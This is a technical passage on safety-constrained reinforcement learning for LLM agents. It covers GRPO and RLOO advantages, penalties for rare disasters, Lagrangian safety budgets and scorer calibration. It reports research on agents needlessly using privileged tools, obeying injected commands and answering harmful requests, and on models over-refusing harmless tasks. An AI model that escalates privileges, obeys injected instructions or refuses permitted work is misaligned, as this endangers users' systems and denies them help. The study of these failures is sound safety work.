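At C = 10 the disaster scores −9 and lowers the group's mean to −0.625. The three attempts that achieved nothing are now above average, so the update makes their actions more probable. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 makes the disaster's advantage only about 1 per cent more negative and nearly erases the difference between the advantages of success and failure. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes the same effect when a reward model occasionally gives an extreme score, which shrinks the other samples' advantages towards zero or gives them the wrong sign.

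RLOO doesn't prevent the change of sign. At C = 10 it gives the successes an advantage of +1.86, the failures +0.71 and the disaster −9.57. But it keeps the difference between success and failure at 8/7 in every group of eight, while GRPO's difference falls from 2.07 in a group of five clean successes and three failures to 0.31 in this one.

The wrong sign does little harm if disasters are rare. RLOO gives a harmless failure an advantage of +0.71 in this group and −0.71 in the same group without the disaster. When disasters occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the second case is far more common, so the average advantage of harmless failures stays negative. A critic avoids this occasional error because its forecast for one attempt doesn't depend on what happened in the other seven.

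### Which steps take the blame

Under outcome-only GRPO, the harmless folder listing receives the same advantage of −2.65 as the fatal deletion. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a shared advantage has the wrong sign for a step. It used a second language model to split a trained model's solutions to 500 problems from the MATH benchmark into steps and judge each step without seeing whether the final answer was right. In correct solutions, 6.6 per cent of the steps were wrong but received a positive advantage. In incorrect solutions, 51.5 per cent of the steps were right but received a negative one.

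Other trajectories may cancel out a wrong sign in one, so these figures do not prove that training teaches the wrong steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the result of training instead. They put a four-billion-parameter model in identical situations before and after GRPO and scored 16 next actions from each version. The trained model's actions had a higher average score in only 46.8 per cent of situations in a programming task and 42.8 per cent in a grid game called FrozenLake. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097.

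Training on the final result improved the model mostly by teaching it to recover from errors. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a mistake just before the situation, the trained model did better in 67.3 per cent of the programming cases and 65.7 per cent of the FrozenLake cases. This matters for safety because recovery helps when a program fails a test but not when the database is gone, and Zhu and colleagues list database operations among the risky uses. Their step scores measure progress on the task, though, so the study doesn't show that harmful actions became more common. Using a critic didn't fix the training either, since PPO performed about as well as GRPO on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, when the agent had few turns.

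Near misses show the problem most clearly, because the final result contains no sign of them. Suppose the agent switches to the administrator account in 2.5 of every 1,000 attempts and loses the database in 40 per cent of those, which gives the overall harm rate of 1 in 1,000. About 2.0 per cent of groups of eight then contain a switch. In 60 per cent of these groups no database is lost, and the switch gets a positive advantage if the task succeeded. *TRCA* (2026), which proposes step-level scores for agents, similarly notes that outcomes alone cannot rank failed attempts that end the same way, even if they took different steps.

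### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

If all members of a group receive the same total reward, every advantage is zero. Yu and colleagues found that in a GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight, 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (58.77 per cent) produced zero-variance groups, which wasted more than 46 million generated tokens. The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in the run to 61.8 per cent late in the run as the model improved.

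Agents have this problem too. *RC-GRPO* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on examples of tool use, the usual preparation for reinforcement learning, can make an agent so consistent that its attempts at one task barely differ. The problem is far worse than in either case when cost is considered on its own. If the harmful action occurs in 1 in 1,000 attempts, all attempts have the same cost in 99.2 per cent of groups.

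A zero for eight clean attempts does little damage. The trouble is that eight violations also get a zero. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models on harmful requests with a safe-or-unsafe reward, half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. What remains of the objective in such a group is the penalty for drifting from the reference policy (weight $\lambda_{KL}$) and, in many recipes, a bonus for variety in the output (weight $\lambda_H$). If all the answers within reach are unsafe, Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy is

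$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{KL}}{\lambda_{KL} + \lambda_H}.$$

Without a variety bonus, α is 1 and the model returns to where it started. Adding the bonus lowers α below 1, which flattens the distribution, and the model learns to be unsafe in more ways. This was observed on difficult prompts, where the rate of unsafe answers stayed high while their variety grew.

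Even so, plain GRPO lowered the rate of harmful answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, covering four models and three benchmarks. In the exception, the rate for Qwen3-4B on StrongREJECT rose from 8.31 to 31.95 per cent. Beacon, the method Chen and colleagues propose, reduced that rate to zero. It shows the model a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt, so the model can still learn from a group whose answers are all unsafe. Beacon also filters trajectories and changes the reward for harmless prompts, which may explain part of the gain. Reference answers are easy to write when the right response is a refusal, but harder when it is a safe way to do a task, such as cleaning a disk.

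When all eight attempts commit the same violation but their task results differ, GRPO and RLOO make the successful violations more probable. Suppose every attempt uses the administrator account and loses a point for it. The mean also falls by one point, so the penalty cancels when the mean is subtracted. The attempts then differ only in task success, and the update reinforces the ones that succeeded.

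Developers often remove zero-variance groups. DAPO does this after the attempts have finished. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes two filters that save computation by acting sooner. GRESO predicts such groups before the attempts begin, and the paper's own method predicts them partway through. None of these filters depends on whether the uniform score is good or bad, so they remove prompts on which the agent always violates a rule along with prompts it has mastered. Stopping a group early could also cut off the one attempt that was about to violate a rule.

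One remedy is to keep the penalty out of the group comparison. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained an agent to talk to a simulated dementia patient. A language model checked each conversation once for serious violations, such as coercing a patient who is becoming more upset. Conversations without a violation kept their group-relative advantage, while those with one got a fixed advantage of −λ at every turn. This penalty stays the same size because it isn't divided by the group's standard deviation, and it applies even when every conversation in the group has a violation. Song and colleagues also used ranks instead of the mean and standard deviation to compare conversations, so that one extreme score could not distort the rest.

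The claim that every violating conversation ends up with a lower advantage than every clean one holds only if λ is large enough, because a clean conversation's advantage is the sum of five ranks between −1 and 1 and can fall as low as −5. The veto also doesn't identify where in the conversation the violation happened, since the polite greeting at the start gets the same −λ as the coercion.

### Agents trained on one safety score

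Two studies from 2026 show how much a single score per trajectory can achieve when harm isn't rare. Yang and colleagues studied agents that use more powerful tools than they need. Each of their 544 test scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three powerful ones with wider permissions, and any one of the six can complete the task. The ordinary tools return a temporary error on the first call. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, chose a powerful tool before trying the ordinary ones in 64.9 per cent of scenarios.

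In training, an attempt earned 1 if it finished with ordinary tools only, 0.3 if it tried all the ordinary tools before any powerful one, −1 if it escalated earlier and 0.1 otherwise, with a small adjustment for efficiency. The −1 applies whether or not the escalation does any damage, so an early switch to the administrator account would count as a violation even in a near miss. The rule also makes violations frequent enough to sample. If the violation rate were 64.9 per cent in every scenario, 97 per cent of groups of eight attempts would include some with a violation and some without.

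After supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, the rate was 27.02 per cent for Qwen3-8B, 18.93 per cent for a smaller model trained to reason at length, and 39.71 per cent for another smaller model. Yang and colleagues compare these results with the untrained models and with a prompt that states the security rules, but not with supervised fine-tuning alone, so GRPO's contribution is unclear. When they applied GRPO to the reasoning model without supervised fine-tuning, the reward soon collapsed to nearly zero. General safety training cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score on the AgentHarm benchmark from 41.9 to 6.7, but the model's use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

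The group formula also discards some of the information in the graded reward. If seven attempts earn 1 and the eighth escalates too early and earns −1, the eighth attempt's advantage is −2.65. Its advantage would also be −2.65 if it tried every ordinary tool first and earned 0.3. The difference between −1 and 0.3 affects the update only when the group contains a third value.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, tried to put more information into the score. Their agent, MOSAIC, plans an action, may write out a safety check, and then acts or refuses. They sampled four attempts at each task, and a language model judged every pair. A win was worth 1 and a tie 0.5, so the safest attempt could earn 3. Correct formatting added up to 2 points, and excessive length reduced the score. A judge that compares whole attempts can prefer an immediate refusal to one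 that came after the agent had opened a sensitive page, which recovers some information about near misses. The score still doesn't capture severity, because the worst attempt gets 0 from the comparisons whether it was slightly clumsy or catastrophic.

The results differed by model. AgentHarm supplied the first two measures, and Agent Security Bench, which hides hostile instructions in tasks, supplied the others.

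| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Injected user-prompt commands obeyed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 55% → 42% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 46% → 29% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 19% → 28% | 78% → 91% |

Phi-4 became more useful and less safe on every safety measure in the table. It initially refused 43 per cent of harmless tasks, and the judge's instructions favoured helpful completion in borderline cases. A separate limit on harm could have prevented this trade-off, but a single score doesn't include one.

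In another run, Agarwal and colleagues had the judge score each attempt on its own. Qwen2.5-7B then refused only 79 per cent of harmful tasks and obeyed 51 per cent of the injected commands. They attribute the gap to timing, which a score for a single attempt does not capture. Another possible explanation is that the judge in that run could answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate". If an agent behaves appropriately 80 per cent of the time, all four attempts get the same answer in 41 per cent of groups of four, and the agent learns nothing about safety from those groups.

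Both studies used tasks that often provoke violations, so they provide little evidence about a disaster that happens once in 1,000 ordinary tasks. Neither study trained the same agent with a cost critic for comparison.

### Unbiased but noisy

Defenders of group baselines can reply that the average update is what counts. RLOO's baseline comes only from the other attempts, so its expected update is correct. In the administrator account example, where each switch has a 40 per cent chance of disaster, a switch gets an average advantage of about −0.40C, the same as a perfect cost critic would give it. Harmless steps average zero. On this view, removing the critic only adds noise and destroys no information about severity, location or near misses.

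The reply doesn't extend to GRPO. *REINFORCE++* (2025) proves that GRPO's normalized advantage is biased for every finite group. The bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which, as *Cord* points out, depends on the attempt being rated.

Discarding groups in which every attempt has the same cost adds another distortion, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove it. Suppose the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 and a developer keeps only the groups of eight whose costs differ. About one attempt in eight in these groups is harmful, so if C is the cost of a harmful attempt, a clean attempt looks C/8 better than average when it is actually C/1,000 better.

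RLOO gives a noisy advantage for a single switch to the administrator account, either about −C or about 0, with a mean of −0.40C and a standard deviation of 0.49C. After six switches, which take some 2,400 attempts, the average is two standard errors below zero. Subtler mistakes take much longer to detect. If a step raises the risk of disaster from 0.1 to 1 per cent, its average advantage is −0.009C with a standard deviation of 0.1C, and the agent must take that step about 490 times before the average is as clearly negative. In a run with 31 disasters in total, that will probably never happen.

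An accurate critic would assign −0.009C the first time, but only if it had already learned the 1 per cent risk. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) sets up this problem. Its value function is the probability of reaching a rare disaster, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 elsewhere. Estimates of this function are unreliable because the system rarely reaches the disaster. A critic trained on too few disasters predicts almost no harm anywhere. Plain sampling takes 100,000 attempts to measure a risk of 1 in 1,000 to within about 10 per cent.

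The usual remedy is to make rare failures more frequent and correct for it afterwards. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) call plain sampling inefficient for very small failure probabilities and train a second distribution that steers a simulation towards failures. *FIRE* (2022), which deals with computing services that move between servers, simulates failures more often than they occur and multiplies each learning error by the true probability divided by the simulated one. A failure simulated 100 times as often as it occurs therefore gets a hundredth of the weight. A developer of the disk agent could do the same with test servers whose database folder looks like a folder of old logs. Group methods also benefit from such servers, so this supports better sampling more than it supports critics.

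### Interference between similar actions

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, go further and deny that misplaced blame is the main reason why agents keep bad habits. Suppose the policy takes a flawed action with probability q, and the action raises the chance of failure by r. The average result already includes a loss of qr, so an attempt with the action does worse than average by r − qr. Weighted by how often the action occurs, its expected advantage (before any division by the standard deviation) is

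$$-q\,(r - qr) = qr(q-1),$$

which is negative whenever r is positive and q is below 1. Flawed steps do get credit in some successful attempts, but they lose more in the failures.

This argument holds only if the harmful action lowers the total score on average. Using an administrator account can make the task easier and add more reward through extra successes than the penalty removes. Training will then encourage using the account, which is correct given the reward.

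Flawed actions can persist even when they get negative advantages. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Liu, Wu and colleagues found that pointless repetition was more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, so GRPO should have removed it. But the share of repetitions that the agent produced in at least five of ten trials went up. They attribute this to interference. Consecutive prompts in an agent's trajectory are nearly identical and the set of actions is small, so an update on one example also changes the model's response to others. To test this, they trained on a single prompt and action and measured how the probabilities of actions in other prompts changed. These shifted noticeably, most of all for the action used in training.

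The command that deletes the server's old logs may differ from the one that deletes its database by a single folder name. Hundreds of successful attempts reinforce the first command, and each update can also make the second more likely.

Liu, Wu and colleagues model the spillover as a constant push c against the correction qr(1−q), which is strongest at q = 0.5. Below that point, in what they call the safe regime, the correction grows as the habit grows. Above it, the correction weakens and the habit can grow unchecked. A rare action can still become more frequent in the safe regime. With r = 0.4 and c = 0.05, it does so until q reaches about 0.15, where the push and the correction balance. With r = 0.009, the subtle mistake from above, the correction peaks at about 0.002, so a push of 0.003 exceeds it at any frequency.

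Under RLOO, a penalty of 100 per disaster would multiply the correction by 100. GRPO discards severity, so a single disaster in a group of eight counts as 2.65 however large the penalty is, and the correction stays below about 0.006.

The interference arises inside the policy network, so a critic would not remove it. Liu, Wu and colleagues expect limited help from step-level rewards for the same reason. These rewards can increase the blame for a bad action, but they may also increase the credit for the good action next to it. They also train the policy to classify actions as good or bad, so that its internal representations of the two move apart, and report better performance on agent tasks. The classification task needs a label for each action, which a final score of 0 or 1 does not provide.

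## Safety budgets and multipliers without a cost critic

A developer who adds a penalty for lost databases to the reward has to choose the penalty's size, and can rarely tell in advance what size will reduce the harm rate enough. With a safety budget, the developer instead sets the highest acceptable harm rate, and training adjusts the penalty's weight until the measured rate meets this limit. Safe RLHF did this alongside a cost critic, but its rule for adjusting the weight didn't use the critic's forecasts, so the same rule can be combined with GRPO.

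### The limit and the multiplier

If $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ the expected cost and d the limit, the task is to maximize $J_R(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi) \le d$. Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a price μ on each unit of cost and look for

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \mu\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The policy update treats μ as fixed and maximizes reward minus μ times cost. The multiplier update then raises μ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, does this after every training step with the rule

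$$\mu \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\mu + \eta\,(\hat c - d),\ 0,\ \mu_{\max}\big),$$

where $\hat c$ is a moving average of the measured cost, η is 0.5 and the cap $\mu_{\max}$ is 10. With a limit of 10 per cent and a measured harm rate of 23 per cent, μ rises by 0.065 per step. If the rate later drops to 5 per cent, μ falls by 0.025 per step.

The rule needs only an average harm rate, which a developer can calculate without a critic. If an attempt scores 1 for harm when it loses a database and 0 otherwise, the average is the number of losses divided by the number of attempts.

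As in Safe RLHF, the limit holds only on average. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) combines multipliers with Dr. GRPO's policy update. It notes that a limit on expected cost does not require the agent to stay within budget on every request, which matters when users set their own budgets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the policy may exceed the limit while the multiplier is adapting.

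The rule also responds slowly when harm is rare. Suppose the agent loses the database in 1 of 1,000 attempts, the limit is 1 in 10,000 and each batch has 32 attempts. About 97 per cent of batches contain no loss, and μ falls slightly after each of them. A single loss raises it by about 0.016. On average μ gains 0.00045 per step, so it takes about 2,200 steps, or 71,000 attempts, to reach 1. A larger η would shorten this, but if η were a hundred times larger, each loss would raise μ by about 1.6.

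### How normalization cancels the multiplier

For prompts that ask for something harmful, Han's base reward is 1 − p, where p is a scorer's estimate of the probability that the response gives real help with the request. Subtracting the penalty μp gives r = 1 − (1 + μ)p. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{-(1+\mu)(p_i - \bar p)}{(1+\mu)\,\mathrm{std}(p)} = -\frac{p_i - \bar p}{\mathrm{std}(p)}.$$

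The factor 1 + μ cancels, just as the size of the penalty did in a group with one violation. For example, four responses with p = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 at μ = 0, and 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 at μ = 4. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in both cases.

The multiplier μ is supposed to give harmful prompts more weight in a batch that also contains harmless prompts, whose rewards favour helpful answers. After the cancellation it has no such effect, and μ keeps rising because harm stays above the limit. In three of Han's runs, μ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7. The trained models gave harmful answers to 10.2 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 8.9 per cent for GRPO without a budget.

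The cancellation is complete because this reward depends only on p. If the reward also includes task success, a larger μ changes the relative weight of success and harm within a group, but it still cannot increase the overall size of the group's advantages.

One repair is to leave the advantages unscaled, as Dr. GRPO does:

$$A_i = (R_i - \bar R) - \mu\,(C_i - \bar C).$$

The other is to normalize reward and cost separately and apply the multiplier afterwards:

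$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R)} - \mu\,\frac{C_i - \bar C}{\mathrm{std}(C)}.$$

For the four responses, with R = 1 − p and C = p, the advantages are as follows.

| p | GRPO, any μ | Unscaled, μ = 0 | Unscaled, μ = 4 | Separate, μ = 0 | Separate, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.34 | +0.15 | +0.75 | +1.34 | +6.71 |
| 0.2 | +0.45 | +0.05 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +2.24 |
| 0.3 | −0.45 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.45 | −2.24 |
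| 0.4 | −1.34 | −0.15 | −0.75 | −1.34 | −6.71 |

With unscaled advantages, μ is the penalty per violation, but with separate normalization it is the penalty per standard deviation of the cost. That standard deviation varies from group to group. If one of eight attempts breaks a rule, the penalty puts it 3.0μ below the clean attempts, whereas if four do, the gap is only 2μ. The multiplier partly compensates because it keeps rising until the average violation rate meets the limit, but it cannot correct the differences between prompts.

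Neither repair helps when every response in a group has the same cost, because each cost minus the group mean is then zero, with or without separate normalization. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless presents separate normalization as a remedy for such groups.

### Constrained GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined GRPO with multipliers for several limits at once and showed that cancellation is one case of a wider problem. Let S be the weighted sum of the reward and all the costs, with weights $\mu_R$ and $\mu_k$, and let $\sigma_S$ be its standard deviation within the group. If g is the policy update that GRPO computes from S, its response to a change in one multiplier is

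$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \mu_k} = -\frac{N_k}{\sigma_S} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, C_k)}{\sigma_S^2}\, g,$$

where $N_k$ is the direction that would increase cost k. The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against that cost. The second rescales the whole update, including the parts that come from the reward and from every other limit, because they all share the denominator $\sigma_S$. Separate normalization removes the second term. (In their method all the weights, including the reward's, add up to 1, so raising one still lowers the others.)

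Normalizing the sum replaces each weight $\mu_k$ by $\mu_k \sigma_k / \sigma_S$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of cost k in the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the sum. This can make a multiplier too strong or too weak. If all eight attempts in a group complete the task and one breaks a rule, a weight of 0.01 on the rule has the same effect as a weight of 0.99.

Girgis and colleagues saw this excess in a small simulated world where an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal. A fifth of the tiles are lava, and the agent's battery runs down unless it stops to recharge. Stepping on lava and letting the battery fall below a tenth of its charge were each limited to 1 per cent. When the program normalized the weighted sum, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers remained small. In a test with fixed weights, even a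 weight of 0.01 on lava cut lava visits nearly to the minimum. With separate normalization, the rates rose to about the permitted level, training varied less across five random seeds, and the agent did its task better. Since the lower rates had already met the limits, the benefit of separate normalization was in performance and control.

### Driving with and without a critic

Girgis and colleagues also compared Constrained GRPO with PPO-Lagrangian, which learns separate value functions for reward and cost (*Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL*, 2026). They trained a vision-language model with three billion parameters on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark in which the model writes a path for the next four seconds. The limits allowed at most 1 per cent of paths to cause a collision, leave the drivable area or go in the wrong direction. PPO-Lagrangian used a second network of three billion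 parameters, with a separate value head for each reward and constraint. Constrained GRPO used groups of 16 paths.

The first stage of the test has 450 real scenes. The second has 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car starts in a poor position or at a wrong angle and must recover. The overall score for a scene is usually zero if there is any serious violation. Otherwise it reflects progress, comfort and similar qualities. Higher is better for every measure in the table.

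| Measure | Stage 1, PPO-Lagrangian | Stage 1, Constrained GRPO | Stage 2, PPO-Lagrangian | Stage 2, Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0.986 | 0.957 | 0.895 | 0.853 |
| Within drivable area | 0.891 | 0.928 | 0.812 | 0.830 |
| Correct direction | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.897 |
| Progress | 0.721 | 0.796 | 0.767 | 0.863 |
| Overall score | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.536 | 0.516 |

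With the critic, the car caused about 6 collisions in the 450 real scenes, compared with 19 without it. The car with the critic also left the drivable area more often and made less progress in both stages. Less progress may explain part of the difference in collisions, since it gives the car fewer chances to hit something. The method without a critic scored better overall in real scenes, while the critic-based method scored better in synthetic ones. Girgis and colleagues call the two comparable. Their results table doesn't include the spread across repeated runs, so the 0.02 gap in the second stage may be due to chance.

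The benchmark gives a critic little opportunity to identify which step caused harm, because the model writes one short plan and the simulator executes it without querying the model again. An agent on a server would run dozens of commands and read their outputs between its first decision and the harm.

Separate normalization helped here too. When Girgis and colleagues normalized the weighted sum instead, the overall score fell from 0.774 to 0.743 in the first stage and from 0.516 to 0.436 in the second. The multiplier for leaving the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the car never met that constraint in training, and its progress kept increasing. *SafeDojo* later used separate normalization for robot policies, with a multiplier that follows the average safety cost of each batch.

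A second comparison used GSM8K and language models of three sizes. The reward favoured short answers, and the limits applied to correctness, format and whether the final answer was an integer. The required rate of correct answers was 75, 90 or 95 per cent, depending on model size. Girgis and colleagues also ran GDPO (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which normalizes each score separately but gives it a fixed weight. The table shows the share of test problems answered correctly, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

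| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |
| GDPO | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
| Constrained GRPO, weighted sum | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |

The critic hurt the two smaller models and barely changed correctness for the largest. With GDPO, the largest model shortened its answers to 127 tokens and scored 12 points lower on correctness than with Constrained GRPO. No method reached the required rate of correct answers on the test problems, although the constrained methods had met their limits on the training problems. A budget constrains the rate on the training distribution, and the rate on other problems can differ.

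### When the scorer misjudges the rate

A script that checks whether the database still exists measures harm exactly. For chat responses, developers usually rely on a scoring model's estimate, and Han found that errors in this estimate can determine how the multiplier behaves. The multiplier settles between its floor and its cap only when the scorer's average equals the limit d. If the scorer overstates the harm rate by b, the true rate is then d − b.

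Han trained a model with two budgets, one for helping with harmful requests and one for refusing harmless ones, each set at 10 per cent. The scorer, a frozen language model with four billion parameters, gave an average refusal probability of 0.18 on harmless prompts where the labelled rate was 0.02, so b = 0.16. With that bias, the multiplier would stop rising only at a true refusal rate of −6 per cent, which is impossible. It therefore kept rising and pushed the policy away from refusals that it hardly ever made, which worked against the harm budget. The opposite error stops a budget from being enforced. A scorer that understates harm by 15 points would accept a true rate of 25 per cent under a limit of 10.

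To check the analysis, Han distorted the probabilities that another scorer, TypeSafe AI's Jev model, returns for yes-or-no questions. Replacing each probability $p$ with $p^{0.3}$ inflates it, turning 0.1 into 0.5, and replacing it with $p^3$ deflates it, turning 0.1 into 0.001. Neither changes which of two responses scores higher. In all three runs with inflated estimates, both multipliers rose to the cap. In all three runs with deflated estimates, the harm multiplier returned to zero, and harm was no lower than without a budget.

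Han calibrated the scores by taking about 200 labelled responses for each question and fitting a function that raises or lowers the scores without reversing their order. This reduced both errors to about 0.01. The penalty and the multiplier update use the corrected scores, but the base reward uses the raw scores because the fitted function has flat stretches that would give different responses the same score.

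On 1,037 adversarial test prompts, the average rate of harmful answers over three runs was 8.9 per cent with standard GRPO, 7.6 per cent with separate normalization and uncalibrated budgets, and 4.8 per cent after calibration. With unscaled advantages, the rate fell from 11.9 to 6.1 per cent when Han added calibration. On HADES, a benchmark that hides the harmful intent in images and was not used in training, the rate was 12.8 per cent with separate normalization and calibration, compared with 28.9 per cent for standard GRPO.

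The improvement came with a small increase in unnecessary refusals. The calibrated model refused 4.0 per cent of 100 harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 1.3 per cent for standard GRPO. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0 per cent, but that model refused 25 per cent of the harmless requests.

These runs were small and short, with a two-billion-parameter policy, 80 training steps and only one response in each trajectory. In one calibrated run, a judge labelled only 3.2 per cent of the responses in the last 20 steps as harmful. A settled multiplier would hold the rate near 10 per cent, so μ was probably still falling when the run stopped, and longer training might have let harm increase again. Han also trained only on harmful requests that the original model answered harmfully some of the time but not always, so harm was never rare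 in these groups.

Calibration would be much harder for rare harms. An error of one percentage point in the estimated harm rate is small beside a limit of 10 per cent, but it is 100 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the scorer still overstated the rate by that much, the multiplier would rise to its cap. If it understated the rate by the same amount, a policy that caused harm in 1 of 1,000 attempts would appear to meet the limit.

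### Fixed weights

Many GRPO recipes set no safety limit and add the safety score to the others with a fixed weight. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, gave all four a weight of 1, and normalized the sum within groups of four responses to adversarial prompts. The safety score of their smallest model rose from 0.42 to 0.70, although the same reward model provided both the training signal and the final scores. With equal weights, a response that gains 0.2 on meaningfulness and 0.2 on actionability but loses 0.3 on safety counts as an improvement. Li and colleagues planned to raise the safety weight and continue training if the finished model failed a safety check, which amounts to updating the multiplier by hand.

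Changing a reward's weight does not reliably change the outcome. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. The length rule was much easier to satisfy than the mathematics, so the model satisfied it at almost any weight. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better.

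The equivalent for safety would be to reward task success only if the attempt broke no rule. Girgis and colleagues tried something close to this in the driving test by using the overall score, which drops to zero after a serious violation, as GRPO's reward. The trained model scored 0.612 in real scenes, below its 0.651 before reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the loss of a graded signal whenever a path violated any rule. Their four GRPO runs with fixed weights on the separate rules also scored below 0.651, ranging from 0.445 to 0.623.

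GDPO also shows a risk of leaving advantages unscaled. On a tool-calling task, the reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the reward for correct format from 0 to 1. When Liu, Dong and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, 0 per cent of outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3 per cent under standard GRPO and 80.7 per cent when each reward was normalized separately. Without scaling, the reward with the larger range can overwhelm the other. An adjustable multiplier should counteract this by raising the weight of the neglected objective, but the paper used fixed weights and did not test one.

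The benefit of adjusting the multipliers is less clear than the benefit of separate normalization. Kancheti and colleagues limited how often a model's reasoning could contradict its final answer and set a minimum accuracy for its image descriptions. Standard GRPO without these constraints produced contradictions in 26.1 per cent of answers. Separate normalization with every weight fixed at 1 lowered this to 1.1 per cent, with an accuracy of 66.3 per cent. Adjustable multipliers produced contradictions in 1.7 per cent of answers, with an accuracy of 67.2 per cent. A budget should allow this small increase in contradictions, because the limit was 5 per cent of correct answers and the multipliers could fall once the model met it.

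Han likewise found that a fixed multiplier of 2 worked about as well with Jev as an adjustable one, with harm at 8.1 per cent for the fixed multiplier and 7.6 per cent for the adjustable one. With the four-billion-parameter scorer, harm was 9.7 per cent with the same fixed multiplier and 7.1 per cent with a calibrated budget. These are single runs, and the adjustable version's results with Jev ranged from 5.1 to 9.8 per cent across seeds. The practical advantage of a budget is that the developer doesn't have to search for a new multiplier whenever the scorer or the task changes.

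### Rates and dangerous steps

A budget controls how often harm happens on average. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would permit an agent to lose the database every time it meets an unusual folder layout, if only one server in 1,000 has that layout. Separate budgets for different kinds of server would prevent this, but measuring the rate of harm for each kind would require enough attempts on that kind.

The multiplier also doesn't distinguish the dangerous steps in an attempt from the harmless ones. Constrained GRPO assigns the cost to the whole trajectory, so the harmless folder listing and the switch to the administrator account receive the same penalty. Raising μ doesn't help separate them, because with unscaled advantages it increases the average penalty for a switch and the noise around that average in the same proportion.

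Near misses have a cost of zero, so the penalty on them is zero at any μ. A developer could cover them with a second budget for switches to the administrator account, but would first have to know that the switch is the dangerous step.

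## Step scores from an external safety model

A developer who doesn't know which steps are dangerous can have another model score them. A *process reward model* scores each step of an attempt, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the finished result. To use a process reward model for safety, the developer trains it before training the agent and normally leaves it unchanged from then on.

Some safety scorers judge whether a step is unsafe in itself, and others predict whether harm will follow. In the five-step database example, a scorer that judges the step itself should flag the deletion at step 5, but should flag the switch to the administrator account only if its rules forbid unnecessary privileges. A scorer that predicts harm should return about 0.40 after the switch, as the cost critic did, regardless of the rules.

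### A predicting scorer is a frozen critic

Developers can train a predicting scorer on the outcomes of recorded attempts. Suppose a policy π₀ makes many attempts at the disk task, and each step gets the label Y = 1 if the agent loses the database at that step or later, and 0 otherwise. For a given state s and action a, the expected squared error of a network f is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - Y)^2 \mid s,a\big] = \big(f - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s,a]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid s,a).$$

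Only the first term depends on f, so the error is smallest at

$$f^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s,a] = \mathbb{E}\big[c + V_C^{\pi_0}(s') \mid s,a\big],$$

where c is the cost of this step and s′ is the next state. This is the probability that π₀ loses the database from this step on. (The cross-entropy loss, which is more usual for yes-or-no labels, has the same minimum.) The scorer is therefore a cost critic for π₀ whose training ended when the developer stopped collecting attempts.

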